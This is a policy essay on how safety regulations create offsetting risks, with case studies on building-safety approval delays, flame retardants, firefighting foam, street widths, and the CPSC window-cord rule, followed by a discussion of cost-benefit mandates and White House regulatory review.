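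The regulator missed this target by a wide margin. In August 2025 the median approval time for new buildings was 43 weeks, and the regulator approved only 39 percent of applications, according to Housing Today (2026). The worst figure is a median of 51.5 weeks for July 2025, which Charlie Pugsley, the regulator's acting chief executive, gave in its March 2026 bulletin without specifying the type of application. Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator triples rate of Gateway 2 decisions* reports an average of 36 weeks for the same month.

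In December 2025, a House of Lords committee called delays in Building Safety Regulator approvals "unacceptable". It had heard repeated complaints of decisions taking more than nine months, and found that the delays were holding up safety improvements and the removal of dangerous cladding (Tuahene, 2025, *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords*). The committee also blamed applicants for basic errors and for failing to show how their designs dealt with fire, and cited unclear guidance from the regulator (The Construction Index, *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee*).

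By then the regulator had begun to reorganise. In August 2025 it put a central Innovation Unit in charge of new buildings, replacing the separate teams of specialists it had assembled for each case. It later began sending batches of applications to outside engineering firms, which returned their assessments in a median of four weeks. In January 2026 it became a standalone body, according to SOCOTEC Building Control's *Building Safety Regulator delays Lords committee report*, and in April it introduced a plan to speed up cladding repairs. In the 12 weeks to 30 May it decided applications covering 14,928 homes and received new ones covering 13,964, according to Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (2026).

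| Period | Median wait, new buildings | Median wait, repairs to cladding and outside walls |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 43 weeks | – |
| November 2025 | – | 44 weeks |
| April to June 2026 | 22 weeks | 35 weeks |
| 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 | 20 weeks | 32 weeks |

The figures for April to June come from the Building Safety Regulator (2026), and the latest from its November bulletin. Waits for decisions on new buildings have more than halved but are still eight weeks over the target. Decisions on repairs take longer, with a median of 39 weeks in London, partly because the regulator is still clearing old and difficult cases. It has been deciding repair applications submitted in 2026 in 22 to 26 weeks.

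Approval rates have also risen, to 95 percent for new buildings and 93 percent for repairs. Applicants may have learned what the regulator wants, or the regulator may have become more helpful or more lenient, and the approval figures can't show which. If the regulator is still as thorough as before, much of the earlier delay added no safety, but if it has become more lenient, some of that delay may have been needed to catch bad designs.

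In the staircase assessment, the department estimated that each month's delay costs a developer about £400 per flat. As a rough guide, a wait of 43 weeks instead of 12 would cost about £140,000 for a 49-flat block, compared with about £1.2 million for a second staircase. At the latest median of 20 weeks, the extra cost falls to about £36,000. These sums don't include the loss to people who wait longer for a home.

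Delaying repairs can also lead to deaths, because residents live behind dangerous cladding while the safety regulator considers the plans to remove it. The regulator had 292 such applications in progress in November 2026, covering 23,479 homes. If each application takes 32 weeks, the buildings will spend a combined total of about 180 years waiting. At the average rate for existing tall buildings, there is roughly a 1 in 38 chance of a fire affecting a whole building during that time, and the chance is probably higher for these buildings because they have known defects. Some of the wait is worthwhile, since a badly designed repair could leave a building unsafe for decades.

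In December 2026 the government opened an independent review of the whole system, according to EconoTimes' *UK Opens Building Safety Review as Housing Delivery Faces Scrutiny* (2026). The review, led by Jennifer Rubin, will examine the regulator's statutory aims, whether compliance costs are proportionate to the risk, and how the rules affect the supply of homes. Its final report is due by September 2027.

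## When a safety rule moves the danger elsewhere

Slow approval of cladding repairs leaves residents exposed to fire, the danger the approval process is meant to reduce. Other safety rules reduce their target hazard but create a different one, or shift the danger to other people. *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) sorts these side effects into four types.

### Four types of trade-off

The type depends on whether the new danger is the same kind as the target hazard and whether it affects the same people.

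| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of danger** | Offset | Transfer |
| **Different kind of danger** | Substitution | Transformation |

Airbags illustrate the top row. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) cites official figures showing that, by the start of 1997, driver-side airbags had saved about 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. This is an offset, because the same group gained and lost. (An AI company's safeguards also create an offset if they send a user to a less protected model.) Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. *The Unintended Consequences of Safety Regulation* (Abdukadirov, 2013) reports later estimates that airbags cut deaths among adults by 24 percent but raised them among children under ten by 34 percent. The passenger-side airbags therefore transferred danger from adults to children.

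Chlorine kills germs in drinking water, but it can also cause cancer. A town that uses less of it substitutes a risk of infection for a risk of cancer among the same people. Fuel-economy rules reduce pollution for everyone, but they can lead manufacturers to build smaller cars that protect people less well in a crash. Graham and Wiener call this a transformation, because both the danger and the people at risk have changed.

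A measure makes people safer overall if

reduction in the target hazard + ancillary benefits > countervailing risks,

with everything measured in the same unit, such as expected deaths. The passenger airbags passed this test by 132 lives. Wiener recommends making the gap between the two sides as large as possible instead of trying to avoid every side effect, and stopping the search for side effects when it costs more than it is likely to be worth.

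With an offset, an analyst only has to subtract the deaths a rule causes from the deaths it prevents. A substitution also requires a way to compare different harms, such as a death by fire today and a cancer in thirty years. A transfer raises a question of fairness, since saving 132 more people than the bags killed doesn't by itself make it acceptable to kill 32 children. A transformation involves both problems, and a single-hazard agency is especially likely to overlook it because neither the new danger nor its victims are the agency's responsibility. In *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), a review of the book, Esty considered this neglect of diffuse side effects the book's most powerful explanation for regulatory mistakes.

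Sometimes a better design reduces both dangers, which Wiener calls a "risk-superior" solution. For example, weaker airbags would spare some children but protect fewer adults, while a "smart" airbag could save more of both.

### Flame retardants in furniture

In 1975 California began requiring the foam inside furniture to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers could choose how to meet the rule, and most added flame-retardant chemicals. *Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives for Hazardous Chemicals?* reports that many also used the treated foam in everything they sold in the United States, to avoid making separate products for California. *Hand-Me-Down Hazard* reports that manufacturers in the United States and Canada used about 46,000 tonnes of one retardant mixture, PentaBDE, between 1970 and 2004, mainly in furniture. It also describes a couch whose cushions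 still contained about 4 percent PentaBDE by weight after more than two decades.

The chemicals in PentaBDE don't bond to the foam, so they escape into house dust. Small children are particularly exposed because they play on the floor and put their hands in their mouths. *A Comparison of PBDE Serum Concentrations in Mexican and Mexican-American Children* reports that dust in California homes contained 7 to 10 times as much of these chemicals as dust elsewhere in the United States and Canada.

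Laboratory and animal studies have linked this family of chemicals, known as PBDEs, to cancer, hormone disruption and harm to the developing brain. In *Exposure to Polybrominated Diphenyl Ethers and Risk of All-Cause and Cause-Specific Mortality*, Liu, Lehmler and colleagues (2024) followed American adults and found that those with more PBDEs in their blood were more likely to die of cancer. A study like this can't rule out that the more exposed people differed in some other way that affected their health.

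For a household with a treated sofa, the rule therefore replaced some of the danger of fire with a possible chemical danger. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much the retardants protected people, and they seem to have given very little protection. The California Department of Consumer Affairs' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2013), issued when the state proposed to replace the rule, explained that in a real fire the fabric cover ignites first and exposes the foam to a much larger flame than the one in the test. A federal laboratory had found no significant difference between untreated foam and foam treated to pass the test. Federal safety researchers had also found that a smouldering cigarette damaged the fabric more when the foam beneath it was lightly treated, so the rule may have undone some of its own benefit.

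The department estimated that furniture fires killed about 50 Californians a year, 44 of them in fires related to smoking. That leaves six deaths a year from other causes, including the open flames that the test was about. If the old rule was preventing another six, which is a generous assumption, it reduced each resident's chance of dying in a furniture fire by about 1 in 84,000 over a 75-year life, in a state of 38 million people. If exposure to the retardants raised the average resident's chance of death by more than that, the rule did more harm than good. No one has measured their effect precisely enough to say, but 1 in 84,000 is within the range of cancer risks that environmental regulators often try to reduce. If the rule prevented almost no deaths, as the laboratory results suggest, even a tiny health risk from the retardants would have outweighed the benefit.

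California's new standard, *Technical Bulletin 117-2013* (2013), tests whether furniture materials resist smouldering, and manufacturers can pass without flame retardants. It became mandatory in January 2015, according to Specialty Fabrics Review. The department estimated that 80 to 85 percent of American manufacturers already met the voluntary standard behind the new one, so the change was fairly easy for the industry. Congress later made it a national requirement, according to Compliance Gate's *California Technical Bulletin 117-2013 (TB 117-2013)*.

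The plastics industry objected to the new standard. The Vinyl Institute's *How Is California Lowering Furniture Fire Safety* criticises it for having no open-flame test, and disputes that retardants are toxic. Candles and matches do still set fire to sofas, but the federal research suggests that the old test hadn't protected people much, so dropping it probably did little to reduce their safety.

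The danger also changed as manufacturers replaced one chemical with another. *Chemical exposures from upholstered furniture with various flame retardant technologies* reports that after manufacturers phased out PentaBDE in 2004, they moved to chlorinated retardants and then to organophosphorus ones, whose hazards are still not well understood. A regulator who bans one chemical at a time may keep pushing manufacturers towards whichever substitute scientists have studied least.

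A federal standard that took effect in 2007 limits how fast a burning mattress can give off heat, which largely determines how quickly a fire gets out of control. Manufacturers can comply by wrapping the foam in a barrier material. Some barriers contain retardants, but others are made of fibres that don't burn easily. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission expected the standard to prevent as many as 270 deaths a year, according to *New Thinking on Flame Retardants*. If that forecast was even roughly right, the mattress rule was much closer to a risk-superior solution than the sofa rule was.

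British officials face a harder choice, between fire risk and exposure to flame retardants. Fire deaths in the United Kingdom doubled from 506 in 1960 to 1,035 in 1980, as foam replaced natural fillings in furniture. Rules introduced in 1988 require fabric and filling to resist a cigarette, a match or the equivalent of four burning sheets of newspaper. *Reconciling chemical flame retardant exposure and fire risk in domestic furniture* (2023) describes these rules as among the strictest in the world, and reports that British household dust has some of the world's highest levels of flame retardants.

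The British tests cover the fabric and use larger flames than California's test did, so the British rules may prevent fires even if California's test did little. If they do prevent many fires, removing the retardants could lead to more deaths unless something else replaces them. In 2025 the British government exempted a range of baby products but kept the main flammability tests for sofas. California had proposed a similar exemption in 2013, arguing that these products contain little fuel and rarely come near a flame. Babies also probably benefit most from avoiding the chemicals, so this exemption is one of the easier changes to justify.

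### Firefighting foam at airfields

Burning jet fuel floats on water, so firefighters put it out with foam. From the 1960s the US military used a foam that leaves a thin film of water on top of the fuel and holds in its vapour. The film spreads because the foam contains PFAS, a group of fluorinated chemicals that hardly break down in the environment. The military's specification called for fluorinated ingredients, and the Federal Aviation Administration required large civil airports to use foam that met it.

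Crews sprayed this foam in training and equipment tests as well as on fires, and its PFAS soaked into the ground and reached drinking water. Researchers have linked some PFAS to kidney cancer and to weaker responses to vaccines. EPA's 2024 limit for each of the two best-known PFAS is 4 parts per trillion, so one gram is enough to bring 250 million litres of clean water, or about 100 Olympic swimming pools, up to the limit.

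This is a transformation, because the foam protected aircrew and passengers from fire but polluted the water that families living near airfields drank. For the firefighters who handled it, the foam was also a substitution, because it reduced their danger from fire but increased their danger from chemicals. Neither the military's fire specialists nor the aviation regulator was responsible for the neighbours' wells.

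The fluorinated foam clearly worked, unlike the retardants in Californian sofas. For a long time fluorine-free foams were slower to put out large fuel fires, so switching earlier might have led to more deaths in crashes. But a rule that requires a particular ingredient gives manufacturers little reason to develop a product without it. In 2018 Congress told the aviation regulator to stop requiring fluorinated foam, and in 2023 the military published a specification that fluorine-free foams could meet.

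Even before then, crews could have avoided much of the pollution and kept most of the protection. They could have trained with a harmless substitute and saved the fluorinated foam for real fires, or collected the foam they sprayed in training.

### Wide streets for fire engines

The International Code Council's model fire code requires roads used by fire engines to have at least 20 feet of clear width. An engine is less than half that wide, but crews need room to unload equipment, pass one another and lower the legs that steady a ladder truck. If parked cars take up 7 feet on each side, the street has to be about 34 feet wide.

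Drivers tend to go faster on wide streets, and a pedestrian is much more likely to die when hit by a faster car. The access rule may reduce fire deaths but increase traffic deaths. The change in risk is a substitution for residents who walk or drive on their own street, and a transformation for everyone else who uses it.

Traffic kills about 40,000 people a year in the United States, or roughly 120 per million, compared with 8.3 per million for residential fires. Most road deaths happen on larger roads that would be wide anyway. If one in ten happened on the kind of street that the access rule widens, those streets would account for 12 deaths per million. If the extra width raised those deaths by 10 percent, the rule would have to cut residential fire deaths by about 14 percent to offset the increase.

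Those shares are assumptions, and the real effect of width is hard to measure. Wide residential streets tend to have more injury crashes per mile, but they often carry more traffic too, and a wide street can feel narrow to a driver when its parking bays are full. The calculation also leaves out the benefit to ambulances, which use the same streets, and heart attacks are far more common than fires.

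The answer probably varies from street to street. On a short street of sprinklered homes, the extra width may do little for fire safety, while on a long dead end, one badly parked van could block the only way in. Cities could also buy smaller fire engines or ban parking in a few places where crews need to work, which might protect people from fire without encouraging speeding.

### Does spending money cost lives?

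All three of these rules created a physical danger. Some economists argue that an expensive rule can kill people even without physical side effects, because it leaves them with less money for medical care, safer cars and better homes. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky summed up this argument as "richer is safer". According to *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017), the decision scientist Ralph Keeney estimated in 1990 that every $7.25 million of cost, in 1980 dollars, leads to one death.

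*The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) recounts how the White House review office held up proposed limits on more than 600 workplace air contaminants in 1992. The office argued that the limits might put people out of work and so damage their health. Senator Edward Kennedy called this "Alice in Wonderland economics". Congress's auditors objected that a correlation between income and health didn't show that one caused the other. They also thought the office was slipping in a cost-benefit test that the law didn't allow for these rules. The office soon backed down.

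The auditors' first objection was a good one, because illness makes people poorer, and education may make them both richer and healthier. When one group of economists added controls to an earlier international comparison, the apparent effect of income fell to a tenth of its size and was no longer statistically significant.

Windfalls are a better test, because health doesn't affect who wins a lottery. One study of Swedish lottery players found that a large win reduced the chance of dying, but a later one found no effect on adult deaths. In the United States, a quirk in the law gave some pensioners higher payments than others born slightly later, and the better-paid group had higher death rates. Broughel and Viscusi answer that many of these studies cover short periods or look only at adults, and that income may matter most in childhood. That is plausible, but it leaves the size of the effect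 very uncertain.

Broughel and Viscusi agree that simple correlations probably exaggerate the danger. They prefer a method that starts from the value of a statistical life. Suppose this value is $10 million and people spend 10 cents of each extra dollar of income on their health. A rule that costs them $100 million reduces their health spending by $10 million. If people already buy protection up to the point where saving one more life costs $10 million, the lost spending leads to one extra death. The cost that causes one death is therefore

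value of a statistical life ÷ share of extra income spent on health.

*The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) uses this method to put the figure between $83.1 million and $133.8 million, with a midpoint of $108.5 million. Earlier estimates based on correlations ranged from about $8 million to $26 million in 2015 dollars.

This method avoids the problem of correlation by assuming that people's last dollar of health spending buys as much safety as they are willing to pay for. The lottery results make it a serious possibility that much of that spending does little good. If so, losing it would cause few deaths, and a rule could cost far more than $108.5 million before it caused one.

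Even so, at the American midpoint of about £80 million per death, the method implies that the £2.7 billion cost of England's second staircases would lead to more than 30 deaths, while the staircases would prevent roughly four. The true cost per death would have to be more than eight times as high for the rule to prevent more deaths than it caused.

For American stairways, the result depends on how many fire deaths they prevent. A $190,000 stairway that prevented every fire death in a six-storey building would cost about $25 million per life saved, well below the midpoint. If it prevented only one in ten, it would cost about $253 million per life saved, enough to cause more than two deaths for each one prevented.

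In 2012 researchers estimated that the cost of fire prevention in Australia leads to between 90 and 225 deaths a year, compared with an average of 114 deaths in fires. This doesn't show that Australia spends too much, because no one knows how many people would die in fires without the precautions.

The harm also depends on who pays. One American study estimated that the income loss that causes one death is about half as large among the poorest fifth of people as among the richest fifth. A fire rule that raises rents could therefore do more harm than one that takes the same amount from landlords' profits.

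Graham and Wiener don't count this effect as a risk trade-off, because any expensive policy could have it, including one that has nothing to do with safety. But a safety rule is supposed to save lives, so causing more deaths than it prevents is a stronger objection to it than to a new stadium. The test adds little where officials can compare costs and benefits, since a rule fails it only if it costs roughly ten times the value of a statistical life for each life it saves. The test is mainly useful for people who refuse to put a price on a life but would still reject a rule that kills more people than it saves.

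### Counting the good side effects too

Rascoff and Revesz argue that analysts who search for countervailing risks are biased against regulation because they ignore ancillary benefits. For example, limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to clean the air, but also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Rascoff and Revesz trace the bias to the 1980s and 1990s, when opponents of regulation took up the study of risk trade-offs, partly to attack rules that the law protected from a cost-benefit test.

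Graham and Wiener had considered ancillary benefits but expected them to be rarer than countervailing risks. They thought organised groups get regulators to move danger onto people with no say in the decision, and that nothing similar leads regulators to create accidental benefits. They also expected officials who noticed such a benefit to seek political support in return for it or trim it.

Rascoff and Revesz reply that this argument covers only transfers and transformations, since a group has no reason to lobby for a rule that exposes its own members to a new danger. A rule's supporters also have good reason to advertise its side benefits, which attract allies. And an official gains nothing by working to remove a side benefit that takes no effort to keep. These replies seem convincing, and they at least show no good reason to count only the bad side effects.

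But agencies may already count the good side effects. Abdukadirov thinks they do so to strengthen the case for their rules, while overlooking countervailing risks. England's staircase assessment is a small example. It counted the reduction in falls during evacuations as a benefit but left out the homes that developers wouldn't build. Both criticisms can be right. An agency that wants a rule will look for extra benefits, and its opponents will look for extra harms, so neither is a reliable source for the full comparison.

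### Were the famous examples real?

In *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, Hansen, von Krauss and Tickner (2008) reviewed a wide range of well-known examples and concluded that only a few were real trade-offs. In some cases the new danger didn't exist or never appeared. In many others, officials had a safer alternative when they made the decision, so they could have reduced one danger without creating another.

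The first finding is a serious criticism of the literature. Wiener wrote that he was not vouching for every example on his list and that some claims were "no doubt exaggerated". For instance, an analyst counting the danger to workers who remove asbestos should subtract the danger of the jobs they would otherwise have done.

The second finding is less damaging, because people still suffered the harm even if a safer alternative could have prevented it. Children died from airbags even though a better design was possible. Alternatives can also be dangerous, as the succession of flame retardants shows. Hansen, von Krauss and Tickner themselves recommend looking for side effects before acting.

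Some trade-offs do hold up when researchers examine them. Abdukadirov cites research on the stricter airport screening introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The extra inconvenience led about 6 percent of passengers to drive instead of fly, and researchers linked it to more than 100 additional road deaths in the last three months of 2002. For a similar reason, American officials have declined to require separate seats for infants on aircraft. But Abdukadirov notes, as Whipple did in 1985, that no one has measured how often safety rules create such trade-offs. Writers choose striking cases, so even a long list of examples can't show whether the problem affects most safety rules or only a few.

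## Cost-benefit mandates

A cost-benefit mandate requires a regulator to compare the costs and benefits of a rule before making it. It is the most direct remedy for a single-hazard mandate because it makes the agency count the rents, delays and new dangers its rules create, which it could otherwise ignore. How much it helps depends on how demanding the duty is and who enforces it.

### Three strengths of duty

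Under the weakest duty, the agency must consider costs but can decide how much they matter. In 2015, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that EPA had to consider cost before deciding to regulate mercury from power plants, but largely let the agency choose how to do so.

A duty to publish an analysis is stronger, because outsiders can check the figures and embarrass an agency that ignores them. The agency can still adopt a rule whose costs, by its own estimate, exceed its benefits. England's housing ministry did this when it called for second staircases, a measure with an estimated benefit-cost ratio of 0.0034.

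The strongest duty is to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs. An agency that can't do this has to change the rule or drop it.

| Provision | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| US Clean Air Act, national air-quality standards | Ignore costs | Courts |
| Proposals to change US model codes | State the effect on construction costs | The code body |
| British impact assessments | Publish costs and benefits | Mainly ministers |
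| Changes to Australia's building code | Publish costs and benefits, and aim for a net benefit | Ministers |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Justify the costs | Courts |
| US Executive Order 12866 | Justify the costs, where the law allows | The White House |

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, requires agencies to adopt a rule only if they reasonably conclude that its benefits justify its costs, and to send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House's regulatory review office. Pildes and Sunstein (1995), in *Reinventing the Regulatory State*, found it surprising that Clinton kept so much of the system President Reagan had set up. Reagan's order had required benefits to "outweigh" costs, and Clinton's softer word, "justify", leaves more room for benefits that no one can price. No one can sue to enforce the order,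 so in practice an agency has to satisfy only OIRA.

The Consumer Product Safety Act imposes a similar duty that companies can enforce in court. Before the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) sets a standard under the act, it must find that the benefits "bear a reasonable relationship" to the costs and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk. It also cannot set a standard if a voluntary industry standard would adequately reduce the risk and most firms would follow it.

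In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act bars EPA from considering cost when it sets national limits on common air pollutants, because the act tells EPA to protect public health with a margin of safety. States can consider cost when they choose how to meet the limits. EPA still publishes a cost-benefit analysis because an executive order requires it, but can't use the analysis to set the limits.

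Breyer, by then a Supreme Court justice, agreed with the result in *Whitman* but wrote separately that EPA could reject a limit that would do more harm to health than good. Rascoff and Revesz read this opinion as explicitly endorsing weighing one risk against another. In Breyer's view, which the Court as a whole did not adopt, an agency that must ignore financial costs can still consider countervailing risks.

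British ministers once had to declare that a rule's benefits justified its costs. They now declare only that the figures are reasonable, as they did for the second staircases. In Australia, the federal and state governments have agreed that changes to the national building code should bring benefits greater than their costs, but building ministers make the final decision. In 2021 the ministers added accessibility requirements for new homes even though consultants had found that the costs would exceed the benefits.

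The International Code Council requires much less. Anyone proposing a change to its model codes must state, with support, whether the change would raise, lower or not affect the cost of construction. Proposers write this statement themselves, and they don't have to estimate the change's effect on rents or how many deaths it would prevent.

### The window-covering rule

Small children can strangle themselves on the cords of window blinds. In 2018 American manufacturers changed their voluntary standard to eliminate most cords on ready-made, or "stock", blinds, but the change didn't cover custom blinds. In November 2022 CPSC voted unanimously to apply similar limits to custom blinds. Manufacturers would have 180 days to eliminate cords longer than 8 inches or make them safe, for example by enclosing them in a rigid cover.

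In CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022), staff estimated that cords of the relevant kinds killed 6.8 children a year. Valuing each death at $10.5 million and adding a small amount for injuries, they put the harm at about $72 million a year. They attributed $31.6 million of this to custom blinds and to dangers that a separate rule wouldn't address. They calculated that the corded custom blinds sold in one year would do $24.35 million of harm over their lifetimes, and that the standard would prevent about $23 million of it.

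Manufacturers were selling about 15.85 million of these blinds a year. Removing the cords would raise the cost of each blind by at most about $35, depending on the type, and the total cost by between $54.4 million and $114 million a year. Redesign and new equipment could bring the upper figure to $129 million. By the agency's figures, the rule's costs would therefore exceed its benefits by between $31 million and $106 million a year, with a benefit-cost ratio between 0.18 and 0.42.

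The Commission found a "reasonable relationship" anyway. It reasoned that the injury was usually the death of a child, that the cost to each household was modest because blinds last a long time, and that Canada had introduced similar requirements without much disruption. When staff tripled the value of a child's life to $31.5 million, the benefits exceeded the costs only under the lowest cost estimate. Under the highest, the costs would still have exceeded the benefits by about $60 million a year.

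A narrower rule covering only vertical blinds, curtains and drapes would have produced a net benefit of $7.8 million a year. The Commission rejected it because these products caused only a small fraction of the deaths. The duty to justify costs did not stop the agency from choosing a rule whose costs exceeded its benefits, because the phrase "reasonable relationship" left it so much discretion.

The manufacturers' trade association sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the rule for three reasons (*Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, 2023).

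The first was that CPSC had used the wrong prices. It estimated costs as a percentage of the average price of a blind, but took the prices from a study of two large retailers' online catalogues, which listed almost only stock products. Custom blinds can cost up to $5,000 each. The judges also found many arithmetic errors, including a calculation in which 54.4 percent of 134,867 came to zero.

CPSC had also kept its accident reports from the public. It had counted 209 deaths and near misses between 2009 and 2021, but couldn't tell in 123 of them whether the blind was stock or custom. The association wanted to check whether the figures reflected older designs that it had already improved. CPSC gave the association only some of the reports, heavily redacted, and argued that it was protecting the families' privacy. The court answered that CPSC could have removed the sensitive details.

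Finally, the court found the 180-day deadline arbitrary. At least 401 commenters had called it unworkable, and CPSC's own staff had recommended one or two years. They pointed out that a delay would reduce safety only slightly, because most dangerous blinds would stay in homes for years anyway. The Commission relied instead on one manufacturer who said 180 days was plenty.

The judges objected that no one could assess the relationship between costs and benefits when the cost figures were unsound. They did not decide that a rule is illegal if its costs are at least twice its benefits, and they accepted that the CPSC could try to eliminate the danger instead of just reducing it. The CPSC could in principle have tried again with better data and a longer deadline, although correct prices would probably have made the ratio of costs to benefits worse.

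### What happened to the blinds

The industry had meanwhile tightened its own standard, and the new version took effect on 1 June 2024 (Window Covering Safety Council, *Revised ANSI/WCMA Window Covering Safety Standard Goes into Effect*, 2024). It bans free-hanging operating cords on custom blinds, and continuous cord loops on those with horizontal slats. It still allows loops on other custom products if a device holds them taut. CPSC had objected to these devices because a buyer may never attach them to the wall, and because it found in tests that a child's head could fit through even a properly tensioned loop.

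CPSC had estimated that the industry's version would bring $9.6 million of the $23 million in benefits. The remaining $13.4 million is equivalent to a little more than one child's life for each year's sales. The industry's version would also have cost more than it returned, with benefits equal to at most 30% of costs. If the threat of a federal rule helped persuade manufacturers to adopt the industry's version, the cancelled rule still did some good for children.

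By late 2025 CPSC was considering whether to modify or withdraw its rule. Its 2026 plan included setting a new standard for custom blinds through a shorter legal procedure, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Fiscal Year 2026 Operating Plan and Commission Nominee* (2026). That procedure enforces safety features that an inspector can readily see and that are already in a voluntary standard. CPSC warned in 2022 that the procedure might not cover requirements such as durability, so a cord cover could pass when new and later break. In *Window Covering Cords*, the agency still tells parents that only cordless blinds eliminate the danger.

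In this case, the strongest duty worked well as a check on evidence but badly as a way of improving a rule. The court exposed mistakes that commenters had pointed out and the Commission had ignored. But cancelling the whole rule was a drastic response to a deadline that staff had already offered to extend. It is much less clear whether the public lost overall, since the rule would have cost between $25 million and $59 million for each death it prevented.

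### Do these duties change rules?

Cost-benefit analysis sometimes makes rules stricter. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing limits on lead in petrol. EPA's economists then calculated that the health benefits of removing lead would far exceed the cost to refiners, and in 1985 the agency cut the permitted amount by about 90 percent.

Successes like this are hard to find, or at least to demonstrate. The economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the research in 2008 and found little evidence that economic analysis had made regulation much more efficient. This is hard to study because no one can observe the rule an agency would have written without the analysis. Researchers also don't usually see the proposals that officials abandon early, expecting them to fail.

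A duty to justify costs also does not ensure that an agency finishes a worthwhile rule. In 2006 CPSC began work on a standard to reduce carbon monoxide poisoning from portable generators, and it had still not finished in late 2025. This poisoning killed an average of 74 Americans a year between 2004 and 2021. CPSC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* estimates that the proposed standard would prevent almost 72 deaths a year and bring $7 in benefits for each dollar of cost.

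The findings that the act requires probably contributed to the delay. Two industry bodies published competing voluntary standards for generators in 2018, and CPSC spent years assessing them. In 2022 its staff concluded that one standard worked better but that few manufacturers followed either. Staff have since been preparing to publish the data behind the proposal, a step the Commission had failed to take for window blinds.

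A defeat in court can discourage an agency for much longer. In 1991, an appeals court overturned most of EPA's asbestos ban, partly because the agency hadn't shown that the ban was the least burdensome way to control the danger. For more than 25 years afterwards, EPA didn't use the same power to restrict any other chemical. Congress removed the least-burdensome test from the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, but the Consumer Product Safety Act still has one.

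White House review can also delay rules, though estimates differ. Pildes and Sunstein cite a 1986 court decision that found an average delay of 91 days for EPA rules with legal deadlines. DeMuth and Ginsburg, who had run the reviews, put the average for all rules at 16 days. Both figures could be right if most rules passed quickly and a few contested ones waited for months.

Congress has sometimes avoided the problem by waiving the analysis. It did so for CPSC in parts of a 2008 law on children's products and in a 2022 law on button batteries, which children can swallow (Federal Register, 2026). These waivers suggest that legislators see the required findings as an obstacle once they have decided they want a rule.

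Carrigan and Stuart Shapiro argued in 2017 that agencies often do detailed cost-benefit analyses too late to influence a decision, and that they should make simpler comparisons earlier.

CPSC later criticised its own methods on similar grounds. In 2024 it adopted guidance that let its analysts test rules with a value of $26 million for a child's life, twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 under new leadership, partly because doubling the value made it look as though the agency was inflating benefits to support rules it wanted. The evidence for doubling was also thin, with only four surveys, none about product safety. There is some case for a higher value, since parents may well pay more to protect a child than to protect themselves. But even doubling the original value of $10.5 million per life would have raised the window rule's benefits only to about $46 million,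 which is below the lowest estimate of its cost.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that cost-benefit analysis favours effects that have a market price. A manufacturer can calculate the cost of a new cord mechanism precisely, but relief from the fear that a child will strangle has no market price. CPSC mentioned parents' distress and guilt in its analysis of window cords but did not assign them a monetary value.

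Break-even analysis is a partial answer. Dividing the window rule's annual shortfall by the number of blinds sold gives about $2 to $7 per blind. Many parents of small children would probably pay that for peace of mind, but most buyers may have no small children, and those who do can often already buy cordless blinds. The method is less helpful for an unprecedented disaster, such as an AI catastrophe, because officials may have no idea whether the break-even probability is realistic.

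Totals also don't show who pays. CPSC estimated that, after subtracting the safety benefit, the rule would cost a household about $24 for every dozen metal or vinyl blinds it replaced and about $219 for every dozen soft sheer shades. Households without children would pay as much as those with toddlers but get almost none of the protection.

Pildes and Sunstein suggested a two-stage analysis. Officials would first compare costs and benefits in the usual way, then consider whether people had chosen the risk, whether it fell unfairly on one group and whether it could be catastrophic. This seems better than adjusting the value of a life until a rule passes, because officials have to defend their reasons openly. But it also lets a determined agency get around an unfavourable result, as the Commission found when it relied on the severity of children's deaths.

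Critics also dispute the discount rate. In 2023 the Biden administration told agencies to use 2 percent, and in 2025 President Trump restored the older guidance, which uses 3 and 7 percent. Publishing results at several rates lets readers see whether the choice of rate changes the outcome, though it doesn't settle which rate is right. The rate matters much less for blinds, which households replace about every ten years, than for a building.

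Companies know their own costs better than regulators do, and benefit from exaggerating those costs. The window-covering industry knew what custom blinds cost, while CPSC relied on shop catalogues. In 2000, Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecasts with results for more than two dozen rules and found that regulators had overestimated total costs more often than underestimated them. This was partly because firms found cheaper ways to comply, but some rules also achieved less than expected.

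Regulators can rely less on industry by looking at places that already have a similar rule. CPSC found that after Canada restricted window-blind cords in 2022, manufacturers there replaced discontinued blinds with affordable new designs. The American court noted that Canada measured cords differently, so the comparison didn't prove that American firms could comply in 180 days. The Canadian experience was still useful evidence that the American rule wouldn't leave people without blinds.

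### White House review of independent agencies

For decades, presidents exempted independent agencies from OIRA's review of individual rules. Congress had limited the president's power to dismiss the commissioners who run these agencies. The exemption covered CPSC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the White House had no regular way to check their rules against wider costs.

President Trump ended the exemption in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, which requires independent agencies to send their significant rules to OIRA before publishing them (Federal Register, 2025). The order excludes the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks (Reg Report, *Trump, in executive order, asserts control over all agencies*, 2025). Agencies had until 21 April 2025 to begin asking OIRA which of their rules were significant (Orrick, *OMB issues guidance for implementing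 executive order on agency accountability*, 2025).

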